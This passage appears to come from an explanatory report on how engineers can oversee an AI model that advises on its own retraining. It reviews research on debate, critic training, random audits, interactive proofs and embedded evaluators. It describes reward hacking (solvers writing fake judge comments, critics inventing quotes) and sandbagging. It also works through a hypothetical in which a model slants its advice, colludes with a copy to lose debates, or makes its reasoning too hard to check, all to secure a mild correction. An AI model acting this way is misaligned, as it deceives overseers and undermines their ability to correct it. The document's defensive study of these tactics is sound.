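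Rahman and colleagues' results also show that a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer can mislead judges who started out right. In the 140 consultancy sessions where this was the setup, only 49.3 per cent of judges were still right at the end. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of all their consultancy sessions and 8.6 per cent of all their debate sessions. Their final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. For the sceptics, the difference was only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

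The comparison is rather unfair to consultancy, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and most advisers would do better. The published figures imply that judges were right in about 84 per cent of sessions with a correct consultant and 37 per cent with an incorrect one. If those rates held, a consultant that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would have beaten debate. Engineers might therefore do better with a single adviser on routine questions. But a model may gain by being wrong about its own retraining, so they have no good reason to assume that it is right 70 per cent of the time on that subject.

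In Carro and colleagues' data, voting after a debate helped, but discussing the debate did not. Groups of people were 63.0 per cent accurate after the debate and 62.2 per cent accurate after discussing it. Judges' more confident answers were also more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0 per cent of those given with at least 85 per cent confidence. Engineers choosing a plan could separately record their votes and confidence before they meet.

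These debates were short and concerned published facts, whereas the evidence about a retraining plan is much harder to interpret.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Training requires far more debates than people can judge, so developers would use AI judges for most of them. Debate has helped these judges less reliably. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

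Larger juries of AI judges didn't help either. But when the seven judges were different models, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after they discussed the debate, while panels of seven identical models showed no such gain. In identical panels, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. These results give some support to varied juries, although the researchers also gave the mixed judges different personas, which may explain part of the gain.

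Debate seems to work best when the debaters can show the judge something new. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see, and debate helped the judges answer questions about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when judges could see all the evidence, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone. The retraining case falls between these, because the engineers can open any training record but can't read them all. An adviser that points to the right record gives them information they would otherwise have missed.

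In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Because the critic could agree, neither debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

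The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. If 60 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 60 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.5 per cent.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
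| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

Only the first three gains were statistically significant. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis for why the gains varied, because they had only five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their June 2026 update, adds a mathematics task and describes the condition for a gain as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

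Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. Accepting a wrong answer is the error engineers most need to avoid if an adviser recommends Plan 5. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Before relying on a critic, the engineers could test it on past repairs whose results they know, to see whether it judges those repairs better than the engineers do. If it doesn't, they have little reason to hold a debate. A reader of Elasky and colleagues' work pointed out that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge.

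### Training a model by making it debate

Debate could have a greater effect in training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what a judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the known answers to the problems out of training and used them only to measure what the model had learned.

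In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight separate verdicts each time. If the judge accepted the solution in six of them, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared some problems flawed and wrote comments that appeared to come from the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

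With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained close to its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. The critic's gain of about two points is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

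In early trials, the critic also learned to fool the judge by writing longer critiques. It won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words on each critique prevented this. Under one set of instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

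When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, though the reply also became accusatory. The researchers think the extra turn helped, but it didn't produce the kind of argument they had hoped for.

Wells and colleagues saw a more serious version of the problem when they trained Qwen3-30B on an easier set of mathematics problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did with consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then attack it in its second, when the solver could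 no longer reply.

These plots came from a single training run per condition, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues think their results differ partly because their problems were harder. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

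In the retraining case, a critic that wins by condemning everything would attack Plan 2 as forcefully as Plan 5. Engineers who believed the critic might reject every serious repair, or choose Plan 5 because it involves the least work. A critic should therefore be able to earn reward by agreeing that a plan is sound. For this to work, the engineers need a way to check afterwards whether the critic was right, and they may not have one.

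In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) expect debates between more skilled models to produce better verdicts if skill at refuting arguments grows along with skill at making them. An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests this may not be enough. Their critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when they trained it on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

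Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating many answers and keeping the ones that did best. Improving both sides this way was no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic, although longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the proposer and critic must be trained together. Selecting among a model's existing answers doesn't change its parameters, so the 2026 method may miss strategies that a fixed critic can't handle.

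### Letting the advisers change their minds

If competition encourages empty persuasion, advisers could instead try to resolve their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues tested a procedure in which two models start with different answers, look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and may adopt each other's answer after each round. The judge then sees the whole discussion. On three sets of expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a debate in which neither model could change its position.

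Their theory predicts that this will help weak judges, provided the advisers have a realistic idea of how likely they are to be right. Let T be the probability that both advisers settle on the correct answer, and D the probability that they still disagree at the end. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the correct side of a disagreement. Leaving out small errors, the judge's accuracy is

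T + q · D

after a cooperative discussion, and simply q after a debate. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer half the time, agree on the wrong one 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise still disagree. A judge who can only guess has q = 0.5 and improves from 50 to 65 per cent. But a strong judge with q = 0.9 drops from 90 to 77 per cent, because the advisers sometimes settle on a wrong answer that the judge would have rejected. In this example, debate is better for any judge with q above about 0.71.

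Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. This makes their procedure a poor choice for advisers that may have a stake in the correction. If both advisers prefer Plan 5, they can agree on it quickly, and the engineers will never see an argument against it.

### When both debaters prefer Plan 5

Debate is meant to prevent such an agreement by making one adviser lose if the other wins, but the advisers may care about more than winning. Suppose A argues for Plan 5, the mildest correction, B argues for Plan 2, and winning is worth 1 point. If both prefer the mildest correction, perhaps because they are copies of the coding model, each also gains v points when the engineers choose Plan 5.

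| Engineers choose | A's total | B's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 5 | 1 + v | v | 1 + 2v |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined total now depends on the plan, so the advisers' interests are no longer fully opposed. If v is greater than 1, B does better by losing. B can lose without conceding by raising a weak objection, such as the plan's poor documentation, and leaving out the log file that would have settled the debate. Because B still objected, the engineers would think they had heard both sides.

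Assigning the sides at random doesn't remove the incentive to lose, because whichever adviser has to defend Plan 2 has the same reason to lose. It may even help the advisers cooperate. If each defends Plan 5 half the time and they always let Plan 5 win, each earns 0.5 + v on average. If Plan 2 always wins, each earns only 0.5, so both gain from cooperating whenever v is above zero. When v is below 1, an adviser defending Plan 2 can still do better by breaking the arrangement and winning, but two copies of one model might each predict that the other will keep to it.

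The engineers could raise the reward for winning above v, but they don't know what v is. Episodic reward and a critic unrelated to the target can each reduce v, just as they reduce a single adviser's stake.

In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Even with the weakened judge, training overrode the instructions enough that the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the instruction to mislead. But the critic continued to invent errors, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

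This is encouraging, because the same model played both sides and still learned to compete. But Kenton and colleagues call an instruction to mislead a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. An instruction gives a model no stake in whether the judge accepts a wrong answer. The model also trained on the same kind of mathematics problem again and again, whereas a debate about its own retraining might come up once a year, and it could lose that debate on purpose while competing honestly in all the others.

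The debates in these experiments were about COVID-19, scientific facts, stories, exam questions, code, puzzles and mathematics, not the models' own correction. No experimenter gave the debaters a stake in which answer was true. The results therefore provide evidence about whether debate exposes mistakes and empty persuasion, but very little about whether it would expose a shared preference for Plan 5.

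### What the overseers give up

A debate takes more computation than a single recommendation. Over three rounds, two advisers write six texts, while one adviser would write three. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that engineers can avoid most of this extra computation by asking for one recommendation and one critique. It is harder to avoid in training. Kenton and colleagues had to train in smaller steps to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the model took longer to reach its peak accuracy. Separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory needed for their parameters.

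Human time may be the bigger constraint. If comparing two plans took 11 minutes, as a COVID-19 claim did in Rahman and colleagues' study, comparing all 28 pairs among the eight plans would take just over five hours. A knockout contest would need only seven debates, or 77 minutes, but one bad verdict could eliminate the best plan. Both figures are too low, since claims about retraining would take longer to check.

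In theory, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. They find that this number is small even for complex questions. In the earlier dispute about 1,024 test records, for example, the engineer had to follow ten splits and read one record. But the measure doesn't include the time it takes to understand what the judge inspects, and an engineer might need a week to make sense of a single line about the model's internal state.

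Word limits in the debates stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge, but they also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues consider this a loss and would like a less restrictive way to keep the two sides balanced.

Some questions about the eight plans would remain unsettled however long the advisers argued. How much delay a deeper repair is worth depends on what the engineers value, so the advisers can't settle it by citing records. If both advisers share a false belief about retraining, neither will challenge it. And if Plan 5 leaves the model's aim in place but no existing test detects it, B can say the aim is still there and A can deny it, with neither able to offer evidence the engineers can check.

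## How can overseers audit an AI's recommendations about its own correction?

Engineers can also check a recommendation by working out the answer themselves. They would learn little from a single recommendation of Plan 5, because an honest adviser could recommend it by mistake. But an adviser that protects its own objective should favour milder corrections repeatedly, and engineers can look for this pattern by auditing many recommendations.

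### The procedure

Suppose the developer regularly consults the coding model about its own corrections, from full retraining to small changes in its permissions. An audit could work as follows.

1. Software records every recommendation as soon as the model gives it, together with the question, the options and everything the model had read.
2. A random draw selects some of the recorded cases. The draw takes place after the recommendation, so the model can't tell which cases people will check.
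3. Reviewers who haven't seen the recommendation study the case and choose an option.
4. An auditor compares their choice with the model's.
5. Where the choices differ, the auditor notes which one would change the model less, and tests whether the model's choices lean that way.

For the last step, someone must rank the options from mildest to deepest before the comparison. The engineers don't know what each plan would do to the model's objective, so they would have to rank the plans by something they can observe, such as the amount of retraining. Plan 5 would rank as mild because it is cheap and narrow. A long, expensive plan that also left the objective unchanged would rank as deep, and the audit would miss a model that favoured it.

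Suppose the auditors review 100 cases and find 20 in which the model and the reviewers disagreed, with the model choosing the milder option in 15 of them. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, at least 15 of the 20 would be milder only about 2 per cent of the time. That is good evidence that the model favours milder options, but not that it does so out of self-interest. The model may know that a mild repair is enough, or the reviewers may be too cautious because they don't have to pay for the deeper repair.

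The developer should keep the audit results out of the model's training, or the model might learn to pass the audit, much as agents learned to evade the tampering detector.

### Asking about a different system

The engineers can test whether the model favors itself by asking about the same case twice. In a new conversation, they give it a copy of the case file with the names changed and say that the flawed system belongs to another developer. The other facts are the same, so the best plan should be the same too. If the model recommends Plan 5 for itself and Plan 2 for the other system, its stake in its own case is the likely reason.

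A single change of advice could be due to chance, because language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. The engineers therefore need many pairs, and they should repeat some questions unchanged to see how often the advice varies anyway. Suppose the advice changes in 12 of 40 pairs, and in 10 of those 12 the model is milder towards itself. Chance alone would produce at least 10 out of 12 about 2 per cent of the time. Overcautious reviewers can't have caused this result, because the comparison doesn't use their choices.

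An adviser that flatters the engineers would pass the test, because they hope for the cheap plan whichever system they ask about. An adviser that is reluctant to harm any AI would also pass, because it would recommend equally mild corrections in both versions. To detect flattery, the engineers could instead vary what they seem to hope for, by mentioning a tight deadline in one version and a generous one in the other.

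The model might also recognise the disguised case as its own, because it wrote much of the code in the file. Rewriting the records in another style would help, though a capable model might still recognise the fault.

### What a hundred audits can catch

Let s be the share of recommendations that are slanted, r the probability that a reviewer recognises a slanted one, and n the number of random audits. The probability of catching at least one is

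1 − (1 − s · r)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of recommendations are slanted and reviewers recognise half of those, 100 audits catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. If reviewers recognise only one in ten, the probability falls to about 39 per cent.

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 audits find nothing and reviewers recognise half of all slanted advice, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 6 per cent of recommendations are slanted. If reviewers recognise one in ten, that upper limit rises to about 30 per cent.

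Catching one slanted recommendation also doesn't prove that the adviser is biased, because an honest adviser makes mistakes too. Suppose honest mistakes produce 20 disagreements, ten where the adviser is milder and ten where it is stricter, and slanted advice adds three milder ones. The split is then 13 to 10, and chance alone would produce 13 or more milder recommendations out of 23 about a third of the time.

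Random audits are least effective when an AI rarely slants its recommendations. If only one of 1,000 recommendations is slanted, a random audit of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of including it. If the reviewer has an even chance of recognising it, the overall chance of catching it is about 5 per cent. Auditing all 1,000 would raise this only to 50 per cent.

A self-interested model could slant only its choice among the eight plans, since it has far more to gain from Plan 5 than from slanting advice about minor permissions. If the engineers audit one case in ten, they will probably carry out Plan 5 without checking it. A later audit may not help, because Plan 5 also removes the evidence of the fault.

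Overseers should check every decisive recommendation before they act on it. A single reviewer who recognises half of all slanted advice will still miss the other half. Three such reviewers working separately would all miss it one time in eight, provided they don't share blind spots.

### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

All of these figures depend on how often reviewers notice that an AI is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured this with people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

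In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They then discussed each question with an OpenAI model and answered again. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The discussion raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

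Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, 192 in all. Participants got 72 of these right (38 per cent). In 20 of the 72 cases, the model happened to argue for the correct answer during the discussion. In 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. If only those 40 count as recognising a mistake, r is about 21 per cent. If 5 per cent of recommendations are slanted, 100 audits at that rate would have a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one.

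The participants had little expertise and spent about seven minutes on each question, so engineers should do better. But Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

The second study allowed more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right three times out of four. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it.

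Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims. Engineers could easily make the same mistake with Plan 5 by confirming its real advantages and becoming more confident in the whole plan.

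Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 per cent, so reading GPT-4's answer first had barely helped the others. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106, though two others scored only 50 and 58. The group is too small to establish much, but it supports having reviewers do their own work before they see the AI's recommendation. Reviewers can't catch an error they share with the AI. Working first may not make them more accurate on average, but it makes them less likely to share the AI's errors.

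Hiding the recommendation may not be enough if reviewers can guess it. Engineers who know that the model usually suggests cheap repairs will expect Plan 5 and may look for reasons to agree. Reviewers from another team, who don't know which model gave the advice, would find the recommendation harder to guess.

Reading arguments on both sides may also help overseers. In the first study, half the participants read the model's arguments for each answer before talking to it. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

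The wider research on trust in AI advice is also discouraging. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on content creation.

### Verifying an answer by questioning

If reviewers can't work out the answer themselves, they can still question the AI about it. An explanation alone isn't enough, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer, and it can mislead reviewers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong but convincing answers.

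Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead ask when a person can verify an AI's claim without knowing how the AI produced it. They borrow from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Passing a question counts as evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing, however the AI answers.

Suppose the coding model claims that Plan 2's training data cover all 100 tricks on the engineers' list. An engineer picks a trick at random, asks the model to point to the examples that cover it, and reads them. If the data omit any tricks, the engineer has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking one of them. The model's answers can't change that chance, because the list and the data are fixed.

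Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the engineer performs correctly, which is 0.99 here. Let c be the lowest probability that the engineer performs the check correctly, say 0.9. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q) = 0.991.

The engineer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time the claim passes a check, and rejects the claim at the first failure. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that this probability stays within δ even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the engineer has asked.

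With δ at 0.05, the score must reach 20, which takes 332 passed checks. If the engineers could assume that any false claim would leave out at least ten tricks, 32 checks would be enough. Random questions, like random audits, find widespread faults faster than single ones. The engineers would do better to look for a single missing trick by going through the whole list twice. That takes 200 checks and, at the same reliability, would miss the trick at most 1 per cent of the time.

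Every extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim, because the model may cite the wrong example or the engineer may misread it. A review therefore needs enough checks to expose false claims, but not so many that it is likely to reject true ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The verifier can multiply the matrices in full or run five short random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time.

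| Review | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One full calculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If the verifier will tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a true one, only the short tests qualify. The full calculation is exact, but a person is more likely to make a mistake in it. This result depends on assumed rates of human error, and a somewhat easier full calculation would also qualify.

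The AI's answers can influence which questions the engineer asks next, so a model trained to protect Plan 5 could steer the engineer away from the plan's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed share of the checks for items drawn at random from the full list. The engineer can use the rest to follow up suspicions, but the proof assumes that those checks find no problems.

The method can't establish whether Plan 5 would remove the model's aim of passing tests, which is what the engineers most want to know. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every possible input, and a claim that the aim is gone is of that kind. Nobody can list all the situations in which the aim might appear, so the engineers can't sample them at random. They can verify the facts behind a recommendation, such as which tricks a plan's data cover, but not the conclusion that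 the plan will work.

No one has tested the method with people yet. In simulations with language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 6.1 per cent of the wrong answers, or 9.1 per cent when Sonnet had also been told that the verifier was smaller and to keep up a convincing defence. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted 32.1 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25.0 per cent of its right ones. Haiku wasn't following the formal procedure, so these results don't test the proof, but they do suggest that questioning helps little when the subject is too hard for the questioner.

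### Searching the adviser for a hidden objective

Before an adviser recommends anything, auditors can also check whether it has an objective that would bias its advice. If they found that the coding model's objective is to pass tests, the engineers would know to distrust its opinion of Plan 5.

Researchers practise such searches in auditing games, in which one group gives a model a flaw and others try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately perform below their ability. Sandbagging matters here because a model that concealed what it knew about its own faults would give poor advice on fixing them.

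The organisers of an auditing game know what the auditors should find, so they can measure how often the auditors succeed. Developers need this success rate to interpret a search that finds nothing. But an objective researchers planted may be easier to find than one a model acquired by accident during training.

Work in 2026 has turned to flaws that nobody planted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the AI safety organisation's plan to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. A model that slanted its advice to secure Plan 5 would be attempting this kind of subversion. The investigators will look at whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind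 it.

Earlier joint work by the two organisations is relevant to both self-interested and flattering advisers. Apollo Research reports two findings from it. First, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, so a model that recognises that it is being audited may give better advice only during the audit. Second, as reward training continues, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders.

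Such findings may also not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Overseers should therefore still check a decisive recommendation when a search finds no hidden objective.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

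Outside auditors can examine only what the developer lets them see. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic would give its evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. They could watch training runs, interview staff and study the company's methods for developing and releasing models. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to NPR, includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

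An auditor with this kind of access could investigate the eight plans in ways that an outsider who receives only the finished model could not. They could read the conversation in which the model recommended Plan 5 and find out whether the model had also helped write the list of plans. They could ask the engineers how they chose among the plans, and test saved versions of the model from before and after retraining.

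The first agreements offered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The company agreed to share some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

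| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, samples of behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
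| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's access is the most relevant to corrections because it includes records of OpenAI's interventions in training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes relevant work, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

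In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain employees. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor working under these terms might learn that Plan 5 had failed but would struggle to find out why the engineers chose it.

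The assessors also can't publish everything they learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers are then less likely to overrate a favourable report, because they know what the assessors couldn't check.

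Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval of full reports and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information.

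Auditors' independence is also a problem. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team interviews. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Such powers let a company influence its own audit, much as a model can influence its own correction. The risk is greatest when the company prefers the cheaper repair and the model recommends it.

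### What the overseers give up

Independent checking takes a lot of expert time. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, a 20-minute check cost $17.50, so 100 checks would cost $1,750. A proper study of eight retraining plans might take a team three months, and 100 such studies would take the same team 25 years. Developers can therefore audit small decisions at random and fully check an occasional large one. A developer that makes only 50 such large decisions a year would need two years to accumulate 100 audits, even if it audited every one, and it might replace the model before then.

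Checking also delays action when fast advice would be most useful. If the engineers must finish the three-month study before acting on the model's recommendation, the recommendation saves them no time. They could shorten the study by examining only Plan 5 and its strongest alternative, but the reviewers would then know that the model had probably recommended one of the two.

Reviewers short of time may hand the checking to other AI systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the agents are related to the AI they are checking, they may also share its blind spots.

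The procedure works least well when the adviser knows more than its reviewers. Suppose that, when choosing between two plans, the adviser picks the better one 90 per cent of the time and the reviewers do so 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 per cent of cases, and the adviser will be right in about four out of five of those. Engineers who always sided with the reviewers would lose most of what the adviser could contribute.

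The engineers can instead investigate each disagreement by checking the facts behind the recommendation or trying both plans on copies of the model. Some recommendations may still be too advanced for anyone to reproduce or test. If the engineers refuse to follow these, they lose the repairs that only the model could have found, but if they follow them unchecked, a model that wants Plan 5 can get it by making its reasoning too difficult to check.

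## What does each safeguard cost on the same decision, and which can be combined?

Each safeguard has a different drawback for the engineers. An erasure leaves them without advice, a plan number comes without reasons, and an audit takes up their colleagues' time. Four measures make these drawbacks easier to compare: which questions the engineers can no longer ask, how much accuracy they lose on the remaining questions, how long they must wait before acting, and how much human or computing effort the safeguard requires.

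Researchers often call the burden of a safety measure a "safety tax", but they define it differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data. An audit would have no safety tax by that definition, because it doesn't involve fine-tuning the model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, include any cost, monetary or not, that developers must bear to make a system safe.

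### Why competing developers avoid the cost

Dung and Mai point out that the AI systems of 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because too many developers would gain by ignoring it. The more developers have to give up to use a safeguard, the stronger their incentive to skip it.

A laboratory loses more from delay when it is racing others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the added risk. In the model, three racing laboratories get through the critical period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly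 risks, by about 0.083. Without the contest for the prize, a reduction of about 0.0075 would be enough. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partially. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not an estimate, and the model covers the overall pace of research, not single corrections.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A developer that is behind may therefore be the most likely to drop an expensive safeguard, and its engineers would be the most tempted by Plan 5.

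### One thousand decisions

Suppose a large developer makes 1,000 decisions a year that resemble the choice among eight plans but are smaller. Every number in this list is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Studying a case without advice takes 40 engineer-hours and one week.
- Reading a written recommendation, checking it and deciding takes one hour. With only a plan number, it takes six minutes.
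- The draw erases one answer in 100.
- Decoupled approval requires one score per decision, at half an hour each.
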